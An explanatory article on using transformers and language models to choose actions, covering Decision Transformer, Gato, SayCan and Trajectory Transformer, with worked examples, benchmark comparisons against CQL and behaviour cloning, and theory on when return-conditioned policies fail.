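# Decision Transformer, Gato and SayCan: using sequence models and language models to choose actions

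## The idea that choosing actions is a kind of sequence prediction

Decision Transformer, Gato and SayCan are three systems from 2021 and 2022 in which a transformer chooses actions. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as GPT, which continue a piece of text. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) at UC Berkeley, Facebook AI Research and Google Brain trained a transformer on recordings of video games and simulated walking bodies, then made it act by giving it a high target score. In April 2022, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) at Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots introduced SayCan in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They used a language model to rank the short routines that a kitchen robot could already perform. A month later, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind introduced Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained one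 network to imitate specialist agents on hundreds of tasks.

The idea behind all three systems is that a record of behaviour is like a sentence. Observations and actions come in order, so a model that can predict the next word might also predict the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents this as an intuition that transformers, which find patterns in sequences of words, may also find them in sequences of decisions. The intuition is fair, but a text predictor only has to produce text that resembles what people write, whereas a robot that exactly copies its recorded behaviour also copies the mistakes in it.

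### A robot that fetches a cup

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen counter and hand it to someone on the sofa. At each step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. After each action, it receives a reward, a number chosen by the task's designer. Here the robot loses 1 for every step, which encourages it to finish quickly, and gains 10 for handing over the cup. One attempt is called an episode, the record of an episode is a trajectory, and the total reward is the return.

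Suppose the log holds three trajectories:

- A: go to the counter, grasp slowly, go to the sofa, hand over the cup. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 9, so the return is 6.
- B: go to the window, then do everything in A. The return is 5.
- C: go to the counter, grasp fast, knock the cup to the floor. The rewards are −1 and −1, so the return is −2.

The return-to-go at a given step is the reward still to come. At the counter, just before the grasp, it is 7 in A, 7 in B and −1 in C.

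Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a log like this one, without further trials. This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent can try things out. For example, no recording shows the robot throwing the cup to the sofa, so the agent can't learn from the log whether throwing works.

The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. This training doesn't use the rewards, so at the counter, a robot cloned from these three trajectories grasps slowly two times in three and fast one time in three, the same proportions as in the log.

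Temporal-difference learning does use them. It trains a value function, which estimates the reward to expect from a state, by making each estimate agree with the reward received plus the next estimate. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update as

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the current state, r is the reward, s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With η and γ set to 1 and every estimate starting at 0, one pass through trajectory A from beginning to end gives the correct estimate of 9 for standing at the sofa with the cup, but −1 for the starting position. The effect of the 9 moves back one step on each pass, and on the fourth pass the estimate for the starting position becomes 6. The same pattern appears in Murphy's example of a short corridor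 with a reward at one end and γ at 0.9. Over three successive episodes, the estimates rise to 1, 0.9 and 0.81, each one cell further from the reward.

Because the episodes in a log are finished, we can compute the true return-to-go at every step by adding up the rewards from that step on. We can then train a policy to reproduce the recorded action given the observation and the return-to-go. If the robot at the counter is given a return-to-go of 7, it grasps slowly, because only the slow grasp led to a 7 in the log. This is called a return-conditioned policy, and it amounts to behaviour cloning with one more input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the approach as prediction "instead of learning a Bellman backup", which is the step that updates one estimate using another.

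One reason to avoid that step, Murphy notes, is that temporal-difference learning can diverge when the value function is a nonlinear network, because the network produces its own training targets. Chen and colleagues add that discounting can make a policy short-sighted. They also conjecture that a policy which maximises a learned value function will exploit its errors. For example, if the value function overrates throwing the cup, the robot throws it, and in the offline setting no trial corrects the estimate. A policy that only predicts recorded actions gives throwing almost no probability.

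### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention. Each layer computes three more vectors for each position, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. The vector for "cup" can therefore take in information from "broken" ten words earlier.

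In a causal transformer, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), a thesis, describes enforcing this by zeroing the upper right triangle of the table of attention weights. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, one samples a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network can use only the recent tokens that fit in its context window.

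Trajectory A, from the counter onwards, can take the place of the words: 7, the image of the counter, "grasp slowly", 8, the image of the cup in the gripper, "go to the sofa", and so on. A causal transformer can learn to predict each action from everything before it. Without the mask, the network would copy "grasp slowly" from its own input.

Gato and Decision Transformer, the two systems that train on trajectories, handle non-text data such as joint torques differently. In Gato, Reed and colleagues sort every continuous quantity into one of 1,024 bins, so that an action becomes a short string of tokens, much like a word. Gato then chooses actions by predicting the next token. In Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues feed in each return-to-go, state and action as a single vector. For continuous actions, their network outputs the numbers directly, and they train it on the squared error.

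In Decision Transformer and Gato, "sequence prediction" means predicting what the recorded agent did next. Neither network is trained to predict how the environment will respond. Reed and colleagues leave images and other non-text observations out of Gato's training loss, and Chen and colleagues found that predicting states or returns did not improve Decision Transformer's results. Trajectory Transformer, which Janner and colleagues developed at the same time as Decision Transformer, does predict states and returns.

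### Architecture, trajectories and pretrained weights

Descriptions of these systems often conflate three choices: using a transformer, training it on trajectories, and starting from a language model already trained on text.

Using a transformer is only a choice of network. Before 2021, several groups had used transformers in ordinary reinforcement learning. Parisotto and colleagues, for example, found a way to train them stably. These systems still learned a policy alongside a value function, and the transformer replaced another network.

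Training on trajectories by prediction does not require a transformer. Earlier work on "upside-down" reinforcement learning had trained policies to predict actions from a desired return. Paster and colleagues did something similar with goals instead of returns, using an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network. Chen and colleagues say that Decision Transformer differs from upside-down reinforcement learning in practice mainly in its architecture and longer context.

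Reusing pretrained weights means starting from parameters learned in earlier training. A network with GPT's design but random parameters contains no information about cups, counters or anything else. The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) accordingly treats the use of pretrained language models as a separate paradigm from Decision Transformer and Gato. Its example is a system by Reid and colleagues, who fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT on control data.

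Decision Transformer trains a transformer on trajectories, using GPT's design but none of its weights. Gato does the same but adds text and images, which make up about 15% of its training data. It trains on all of this data from scratch in a single run. Reed and colleagues stress that Gato has one set of weights for all its tasks, whereas Decision Transformer uses the same design for every task but learns new weights for each.

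SayCan is the only one of the three that starts from a large language model already trained on text, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Ahn and colleagues did not train PaLM on actions, but gave it a prompt with 17 worked examples and used it to score skills. These are short behaviours the robot can already perform, each with a text label such as "pick up the sponge". Other networks estimate the affordance score, the probability that a skill will succeed from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained those networks with temporal-difference learning, which Chen and colleagues set out to replace.

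| | Decision Transformer (June 2021) | Gato (May 2022) | SayCan (April 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers trained, and on what | A transformer from scratch for each task, on recorded trajectories from Atari games and simulated bodies | One transformer from scratch, with 1.2 billion parameters, on control data from hundreds of tasks together with text and images | Not the language model. Separately, policies by behaviour cloning on robot demonstrations, and value functions by temporal-difference learning in simulation |
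| What the model reads | Returns-to-go, states and actions from recent steps (30 steps for most of the Atari games) | Up to 1,024 tokens of observations and actions | Language model: the instruction, example plans and the skills chosen so far. Value functions: the camera image and a skill's label |
| What it outputs | The next action | The next token, which is either text or part of an action | A probability for each skill's label, to multiply by the affordance score |
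| How the user specifies the task | A target return | A demonstration at the start of the context | An instruction in ordinary language |
| What turns the output into motion | The simulator or game, which executes the action directly | A decoder that converts tokens back into button presses or arm commands | A separate controller for each kind of skill: a cloned policy for picking up, a motion planner for putting down, a navigation planner for driving |

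As the last row shows, little of SayCan's behaviour is sequence prediction by a transformer. PaLM chooses among labels, while other software, some of it entirely conventional, controls the robot's motion.

Later work builds on both approaches. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on trajectories from thousands of simulated environments, without the language and robot data used to train Gato. Vision-language-action models combine all three choices. Their developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further to output robot commands.

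### Four premises

The idea that control can be treated as sequence prediction combines several claims. A system can depend heavily on one of them and still work if another is false.

1. Among recorded actions, those that preceded the desired outcome are the ones to take. Decision Transformer relies on this whenever someone asks it for a high return. Gato relies on it through its data, since Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return. So does the cloned policy inside SayCan: from 276,000 episodes that robots had collected on their own, Ahn and colleagues kept 12,000 successes. The obvious worry is luck. Add a fourth trajectory to the cup log in which the fast grasp happens to work, with a return-to-go of 7. A third of the recordings that earned a 7 from the counter now used the fast grasp, although it fails half the time, and a policy that has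 learned from them will use it too.

2. A model that predicts recorded actions well still acts well when its own outputs enter its context. In training, every past action in the context comes from the log. In use, the model has produced them itself. If the robot stops a hand's width short of the counter, its next observation may resemble nothing in the log, and each further prediction starts from a worse place. There is a subtler problem as well, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge. A model of many tasks can treat an action that it sampled by chance as a clue to which task it is performing, an error known as self-delusion.

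3. Training on many tasks, or on text, lets a network learn a new control task from less data. This is the main reason to build something like Gato, and it matters because robot data is expensive. Ahn and colleagues needed ten robots and eleven months to gather 68,000 demonstrations. The premise contains two claims, however, and evidence for one does little for the other. Practice at stacking blocks might well help a robot with cups while practice at predicting web pages does nothing for it.

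4. Knowledge gained from text can select actions that work in the scene at hand. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. Text contains a great deal about how people clean up spills and nothing about whether there is a sponge on this particular counter. SayCan therefore needs PaLM only to judge which skills would be useful, and leaves the question of which are possible to the affordance scores. That is a weaker demand on the language model than having it control the robot, and an easier one to test, since one can take the affordance scores away and count how many plans still come out right.

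## Decision Transformer: predicting the action that goes with a requested reward

The only instruction Decision Transformer takes is a number, the total reward the user wants. Its design has few parts, most of which Chen and colleagues took from language modelling.

### From an episode to a sequence

Chen and colleagues rewrite each recorded episode as a row of triples:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

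Here s is the state, a is the action, and R is the return-to-go. R replaces the individual rewards because the network has to choose actions based on the reward still to come rather than past rewards.

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2. The returns-to-go are 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, then 0 + 2 = 2, then 2, so the sequence is

3, s₁, a₁, 2, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃, a₃

The network then predicts a₁ from the 3 and s₁, a₂ from the five items before it, and a₃ from the eight items before it.

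A transformer needs vectors of equal length, but a return is one number, a state may be an image and an action may be a list of joint torques. Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate linear layer for each of the three kinds of token to convert it into a vector of 128 numbers. Images go through a small convolutional network instead. The model then adds a learned embedding of the time step to each vector. In an ordinary language model every token has its own position, but here the return, state and action from the same time step share a position, which marks them as belonging together.

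The network reads only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K is 20 for the simulated walking bodies and 30 for most of the Atari games. If K were 2 in the example, then at the third step the network would read 2, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃ and nothing from the first step.

The model's output at each state's position is the predicted action. The loss covers only the actions and is averaged over the K steps. Decision Transformer uses cross-entropy loss for button presses and squared error for torques.

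### Running the network

When the network chooses actions itself, there is no recording from which to compute a return-to-go, so the user sets the first value and a loop computes the rest.

1. The user sets a target return, and the network reads it together with the first state.
2. The network outputs an action. The game or simulator executes it and sends back a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target and appends the result and the new state to the sequence. It drops whatever is more than K steps old.
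4. The loop repeats from step 2 until the episode ends.

Suppose the user asks for a total reward of 3 in the example. If the rewards are again 1, 0 and 2, the network receives targets of 3, 2 and 2, as in training, and the target ends at 0. But if the first action earns nothing, the target is still 3 with two steps left. If no recorded episode earned 3 in its last two steps, this input is unlike any in the training data, and the next action depends on how the network generalises. The same is true if the user asks for 10 at the start, since the loop doesn't check whether a request is attainable.

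Someone has to choose the target return. For two of the simulated bodies, Hopper and Walker, Chen and colleagues set it to roughly an expert's score. For HalfCheetah they set it to half an expert's score, which worked better because the recordings were poorer. For Breakout and Pong they set it to about the best return in the data, and for Qbert and Seaquest to about five times that.

### Shortest paths from random walks

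Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph of 20 nodes, in which the agent has to reach a goal node. The reward is −1 for each step until it gets there, so the return is minus the length of the path. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps. Some walks reach the goal by chance, and the return-to-go shows how quickly they did so from each node.

In this example the network also predicts the returns-to-go, so the user doesn't need to know the length of the shortest path. Without adjustment, it would predict returns typical of a random walk, so Chen and colleagues shift the prediction towards short paths. They give a path of k steps a weight proportional to T + 1 − k, where T is the maximum length, raise that weight to the tenth power, and multiply it by the network's probability. With T at 10, a path of two steps has a weight of 9 and a path of eight steps a weight of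 3. After the tenth power, the short path is favoured by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. A path length to which the network gives zero probability stays at zero, so the weighting favours the best outcome to which the network gives a non-zero probability.

The resulting paths were nearly as short as the optimal ones. Most matched part of a recorded walk, but 15.8% were new paths that combined pieces of different walks, which is called stitching. Stitching is much harder in larger problems. In their other experiments, Chen and colleagues set the target by hand instead of using the tilt.

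### The results of 2021

Decision Transformer's main competitor was conservative Q-learning (CQL), then one of the strongest methods for learning from offline data. CQL uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each action in each state. It lowers the estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain, which would make it less likely to choose throwing the cup.

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps of play, 1% of the 50 million recorded while an agent was learning to play. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer's score. The last column is for a network trained to copy the actions in only the 10% of the data from the highest-scoring episodes.

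| Game | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with K = 1 | CQL | Cloning all the data | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer came first on Breakout and Seaquest and lost narrowly on Pong. On Qbert, CQL scored nearly seven times as high. Decision Transformer's Breakout score varied between runs by 97.5 points, more than its lead over CQL. On Seaquest, no method exceeded 3% of the gamer's score. Four games with three runs each are enough to show that the method works, but too few to rank it against the others.

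The K = 1 column is more surprising. Without the earlier steps, the score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, even though each Atari state already contains several successive frames that show which way the ball is moving, and standard methods usually need nothing more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recordings mix many policies, good and bad, and that seeing past play helps the network identify which one it is continuing.

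The simulated bodies come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets where an expert scores 100. Each body has a "medium" dataset, from a policy that scores about a third as high as an expert, and a "medium-expert" dataset, which adds an equal amount of expert data. The "medium-replay" dataset contains everything recorded while an agent trained to the medium level. Over the nine combinations of body and dataset, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and behaviour cloning 46.4.

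Decision Transformer's lead over CQL was an artefact of comparing scores from different versions of the environments. Chen and colleagues had copied the CQL scores from the original CQL paper, which used an older version that generally gives lower scores. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine pointed this out four months later in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) and ran the methods on matching versions. CQL's average rose to 77.6, about three points above Decision Transformer's.

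The claim about delayed rewards held up better. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. The door gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Temporal-difference learning has to carry the effect of that reward back one step at a time, through a room where the agent's actions don't matter. Decision Transformer can attend from any step to any earlier one, and here its context covered the whole episode. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, it succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 13.3% for CQL and 1.6% for behavior cloning on all the data. With 1,000 episodes, it still succeeded 71.8% of the time.

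Chen and colleagues then moved all the reward in D4RL's three Hopper datasets to the last step of each episode. CQL's scores fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0, while Decision Transformer lost at most seven points on any dataset. Attention may not be the reason, because in Key-to-Door a network trained to copy only the successful episodes reached 95.1%, slightly above Decision Transformer. Any method that imitates the episodes that ended well avoids the problem of carrying rewards backwards.

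### Is it just cloning the best episodes?

Chen and colleagues raised this question themselves. They ordered the data by episode return, kept the top X% of time steps, and trained an ordinary cloning network on those. They called this percentile behaviour cloning and tried it with X at 10, 25, 40 and 100.

In the cup log from the previous section, episode A had the best return, and B was the same apart from its detour to the window. Cloning the top third of the log keeps A and discards B, including B's good grasp. Decision Transformer can use the good part of a mediocre episode like B. The return-to-go at the counter is 7 in both episodes, so it learns from both what to do there when asked for a return of 7.

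On the D4RL data, Decision Transformer did about as well as cloning only the top 10% of episodes. Over the medium and medium-replay datasets for three walking bodies and a reaching task, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, and cloning everything averaged 39.5. So with plentiful data, discarding the bad episodes before cloning gave nearly all of the gain over plain cloning. On Atari, where a tenth of the data was only 50,000 steps, cloning the top 10% did far worse than Decision Transformer, scoring 28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network learns something from the poor episodes that helps it reproduce the good ones.

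The Decision Transformer paper also objects that percentile cloning isn't a realistic method, since finding the best X requires trying several in the environment, which offline learning rules out. This is fair, but the paper has a similar problem with HalfCheetah, where it sets the target at half the expert's score because that worked better.

Later work has rated the baseline more highly than Chen and colleagues did. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fixed X at 10 and moved all rewards to the end of the episode, the setting that was supposed to favour Decision Transformer. A small cloning network beat it on seven of nine D4RL datasets, averaging 78.2 against 75.4. That margin is slim given how much scores vary between runs, but the cloning network had half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the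 time. When they trained Decision Transformer on the top 10% alone, however, its average fell to 72.9, which supports Chen and colleagues because it does seem to benefit from the rest of the data.

The Atari result has held up less well. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned each method about 200 times on each dataset. Over more than 50 Atari games with 100,000 steps each, percentile cloning came first and plain cloning second, with Decision Transformer behind CQL. Their recordings came from trained agents, whereas Chen and colleagues used recordings of an agent that was still learning. That probably explains part of the reversal, since the requested return is less useful when most of the recorded play is good. The new results also suggest caution about the original D4RL ranking. When Omi and colleagues drew random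 sets of 12 continuous-control datasets, the number Chen and colleagues used, the best method differed from the best on their full suite almost a quarter of the time.

### Does it deliver the return requested?

Decision Transformer's performance depends on the return the user requests, whereas a method that only cloned the best episodes would perform equally well whatever the request. Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that the achieved return was highly correlated with it on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the network could exceed the best episode in the data when given a higher target.

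However, requested and achieved returns can be highly correlated even when they are far apart. A system that always scored twice what the user requested would have a perfect correlation. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the gap between the two, because someone building a computer opponent for beginners wants it to play at a beginner's level. On a simulated four-legged body, the agent earned far more than requested for every target they tried. This may be because the network, when computing an action, puts most of its attention weight on the state tokens and very little on the returns. Tanaka and colleagues built a version in which some layers attend only to the returns, which cut the gap by 54.9% on the simulated bodies and 34.4% on Atari.

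The input has a related flaw. In the three-step example, the returns-to-go were 3, 2 and 2, and the differences between them, 1 and 0, are the rewards already received. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the earlier returns are therefore redundant. In the standard formal model, past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the present situation, and only the latest return gives information about the future. The researchers removed the returns from the sequence, which shortens it from 3K tokens to 2K, and used the latest return to rescale the network's final output before it becomes an action.

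Scores on D4RL improved, and most of the gain seems to come from the latest return reaching the output by a new route, where the network can't easily ignore it. This fits with what Tanaka and colleagues found. Redundancy may matter less, because Wang and colleagues gained very little when they kept the original design and only blocked attention to the old returns.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

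Schmidhuber (2019) proposed using the desired reward as an input eighteen months before Decision Transformer, in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes actions as input and predicts reward. Schmidhuber swapped the two, so that the network takes a command, such as "get this much reward in this much time", and outputs an action. Any stretch of past experience can serve as a training example, because it shows how to earn the reward the agent received in that many steps, even if the agent was trying to do something else. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

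Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. For a small problem one could find the answer by counting:

P(a | s, R, H) = N_a(s, R, H) / N(s, R, H)

Here N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s and earn R in H steps, and N_a is the number of those that begin with action a. In the cup log, two stretches start at the counter and earn 7 in three steps. Both begin with the slow grasp, so its probability is 1. In larger problems, most combinations of s, R and H never occur in the log, so a neural network has to estimate the ratio. Decision Transformer estimates much the same quantity, but it uses a history of K steps instead of a single state and has no time limit H.

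Decision Transformer also differs in that it trains on a fixed log, while the agent of Srivastava and colleagues collects its own data. That agent starts with random play, trains on the result, and then gives itself slightly ambitious commands, requesting a return between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that. It adds the new episodes to its memory, keeps the best, and repeats. Over four tasks with 20 runs each, it beat two established methods in a shooting game and two of three on a simulated swimmer. It matched or trailed the established methods at landing a spacecraft, and it was much slower to learn to balance a double pendulum. When Srivastava and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step, as Chen and colleagues later did, their agent kept much of its performance, while the standard methods became unstable, slowed down or failed.

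They also had trouble with networks ignoring the command. A plain network that received the command alongside the state trained very unreliably, so they switched to designs in which the command multiplies other signals inside the network. After this change, the requested and achieved returns of one spacecraft agent had a correlation of about 0.98.

Chen and colleagues consider their network with K = 1 close to a variant of this approach by Kumar and colleagues. If so, the K = 1 column in the Atari table shows roughly how much the longer context adds, which is a great deal on Breakout and Pong and almost nothing on Qbert.

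### Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine (2021) took the analogy with language further in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. Their Trajectory Transformer predicts all the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in the recording. It sorts each number into one of 100 bins and treats each bin as a token. A body with 17 state variables and 6 joint torques therefore takes 25 tokens per step, while Decision Transformer uses three.

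Because the network can predict states, Janner and colleagues use it to plan. They borrow beam search from language processing, where it finds a probable sentence by extending several candidates at once and keeping only the best few at each stage. Trajectory Transformer keeps up to 256 candidate futures and looks 15 steps ahead, scoring each future by adding its predicted rewards to the predicted return-to-go at its end. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again. Unlike Decision Transformer, which looks for the action that fits a requested return, Trajectory Transformer needs no target from the user because it searches for the future with the highest predicted reward.

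Trajectory Transformer's predictions stayed accurate over many steps, as its planner requires. For a simulated humanoid, the predicted movement looked the same as the real one even after 100 steps, while a conventional one-step model had drifted into physically impossible poses. On the nine D4RL datasets, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, against 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL with the corrected scores. It used bins that each held an equal share of the data. With bins of equal width, its average was 72.6, and its score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data fell from 95.0 to 40.8 because the wide range of speeds made the bins too coarse.

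Planning is also slow. With a long context, the network could take several seconds to choose one action, which in 2021 ruled out controlling most physical machines in real time. Decision Transformer needs only one pass through the network per action.

Neither design fully removes the need for value functions. In mazes where the only reward is at the goal, the recorded returns-to-go gave too little information to guide the search, and Janner and colleagues got their best results by replacing them with a value function trained by temporal-difference learning. In *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems*, Janner (2022) expected the most effective systems to combine sequence modeling with value functions, since a network trained only to predict its data depends more heavily on what the data contain.

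## When asking for a high reward gives a good policy, and when it does not

With enough data, a return-conditioned policy follows a simple formula, so we can work out exactly how far it depends on its data. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derived this formula and used it to find out when asking for a high return gives a good policy.

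### Recorded behaviour, reweighted

Suppose the log is unlimited and the network reproduces its statistics perfectly. Let β be the policy that produced the log, so that β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s. When the user requests a return-to-go of R, the network picks each action as often as the recorded agent took it in the episodes that went on to earn R. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

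π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here P(R | s, a) is the chance that R followed when the agent took action a in state s, and P(R | s) is the chance that R followed from s whatever the agent did.

With the fourth trajectory added, in which the fast grasp happened to work, the cup log contains two slow grasps and two fast ones at the counter, so β is 0.5 for each. A return-to-go of 7 followed every slow grasp and half of the fast ones, or 0.75 of all grasps. If the user requests 7, the slow grasp gets a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or two thirds, and the fast grasp gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75, or one third. The slow grasp always earns 7, while the fast one earns 7 or −1, for an average of 3. The robot therefore averages about 5.7, although it would earn 7 if it always grasped slowly.

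The formula multiplies how often an action led to R by how often the recorded agent took it, and doesn't use the action's average return. It can therefore make a common bad action more likely than a rare good one, and an action that occasionally gets a high return more likely than one that reliably gets a slightly lower return.

### A guarantee for nearly deterministic worlds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then proved a limit on the damage, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They make three assumptions:

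1. The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
2. The log covers the requested return. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly that return.
3. The target is consistent. After each step it falls by the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer's loop.

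Under these assumptions,

average return requested − average return earned ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The chance of at least one surprise in H steps is at most εH, and a surprise can lower the return by at most H, which gives the factor εH². The factor 1/α comes from lucky episodes in the log. Surprises affect up to a fraction εH of all recorded episodes, but the policy imitates only the episodes that earned the requested return. If those are rare, lucky episodes can make up a large share of them.

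For example, let H be 10, so that no episode can earn more than 10. If ε is 0.001 and a tenth of the recorded episodes earned the requested return, the policy falls short by at most 1.2. If only one episode in a hundred earned it, the limit on the shortfall is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. This is a problem because the returns people most want to request are usually rare.

If ε is 0, the right-hand side is 0 and the policy earns exactly what the user requested. Requesting the best achievable return then gives an optimal policy, even if the starting state varies at random. But the user has to know the best achievable return, and that return has to occur in the log. Methods based on value functions don't need either condition.

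### Luck in the log

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step examples to show that a small amount of chance can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent chooses between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded agent chose each option half the time. If the user requests 1, the formula gives the sure option a probability of 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0, because that option never paid exactly 1. The agent always gambles and averages 0.1 instead of 0.9. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because with α at 0.05 its limit on the shortfall is 2.2, more than twice the largest possible reward.

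Requesting 0.9 would solve this problem, since only the sure option gives that return. In another example, no request works. The first action gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten, but the recorded agent took it in only 10 of 100 episodes. The second gives a reward of 1 one time in ten, and the agent took it in the other 90. Each action therefore produced 9 wins. If the user requests 1, the policy chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the first action would average 0.9. If the user requests 0, the only other return in the log, the policy imitates the 82 losing episodes, 81 of which used the second action, and averages about 0.11.

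Cloning only the successful episodes has the same problem, because it trains on the same 18 wins. Gato and the cloned policy in SayCan were also trained on filtered data, so they are open to this error in principle, though its size depends on how much of the success in those data was luck. A value function instead estimates the average return of each action, here 0.9 and 0.1, so a policy that takes the action with the higher estimate chooses the better one.

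The problem is hard to see on the usual benchmarks, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*, because Atari games and simulated bodies are nearly deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. Paster and colleagues built tasks that involve more chance, including a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. Decision Transformer won 57% of the time and CQL, the value-based method, won 70%. Increasing the training data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not help the return-conditioned policy, as expected from the formula, which already assumes unlimited data.

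### Joining the good halves of two episodes

Return conditioning can also fail when luck plays no part. Suppose the robot earns 1 for handing over the cup and 0 for everything else, and the log contains two kinds of episode. In one, the robot starts at the door, goes to the counter half the time and somewhere useless the other half, and never picks up the cup. In the other, the robot starts at the window, goes to the counter, and delivers the cup. A robot that starts at the door should go to the counter and then do what the robot from the window did. Combining parts of different episodes like this is called stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that return conditioning can't do it in general.

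CQL and similar methods can stitch because they learn from single steps. The episodes from the window raise the estimated value of the counter to 1. The door is one step from the counter, so its value then rises to 1 as well, even though no episode contained both steps. Computing a state's value from the values of the states that follow it is called dynamic programming.

With return conditioning, the user has no good return to request. Every recorded episode that started at the door earned 0, so requesting 1 there is unlike anything in training. If the user requests 0, the robot goes to the counter half the time. The target is still 0 when it arrives, so it imitates the episodes that earned 0 and leaves the cup alone. Decision Transformer's memory makes this worse, because its context shows that the robot came from the door, and no recorded robot that came from the door took the cup.

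A neural network might generalise to a request it has never seen, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Some recordings went from the start to the top of the board without reaching the goal, and others reached the goal from the side. A small network that read only the current state and the requested reward did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the recorded route to the top. When the researchers added recordings in which the point left the start in the wrong direction, the small network failed too. It had apparently been copying the most common move until it reached a place where the requested reward affected its choice.

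In Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, some of the generated paths did join pieces of different walks. But there the network predicted its own returns-to-go, with a bias towards short paths, instead of counting down from a target the user set at the start. That probably let it raise its target when it reached a good place.

### Waiting for an episode that never comes

Return conditioning has another weakness when good episodes are very rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment that resembles a choice between two machines. The first gives a reward of 1 for each correct press and the second gives 0.5, and a wrong press ends the rewards. The first machine is better, but the recorded agent pressed correctly on it only one time in ten, compared with one time in two on the second.

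Suppose the user requests 3. The first machine needs three correct presses in a row, which has a chance of one in 1,000. The second needs six, which has a chance of one in 64. The formula therefore favours the second machine, as it does for every request that machine can meet. In an episode of 20 steps, only a request above 10 rules the second machine out. Fewer than one in ten billion recorded episodes earn that much, and the number of recorded episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length. By contrast, a method based on dynamic programming only needs data on what each button does.

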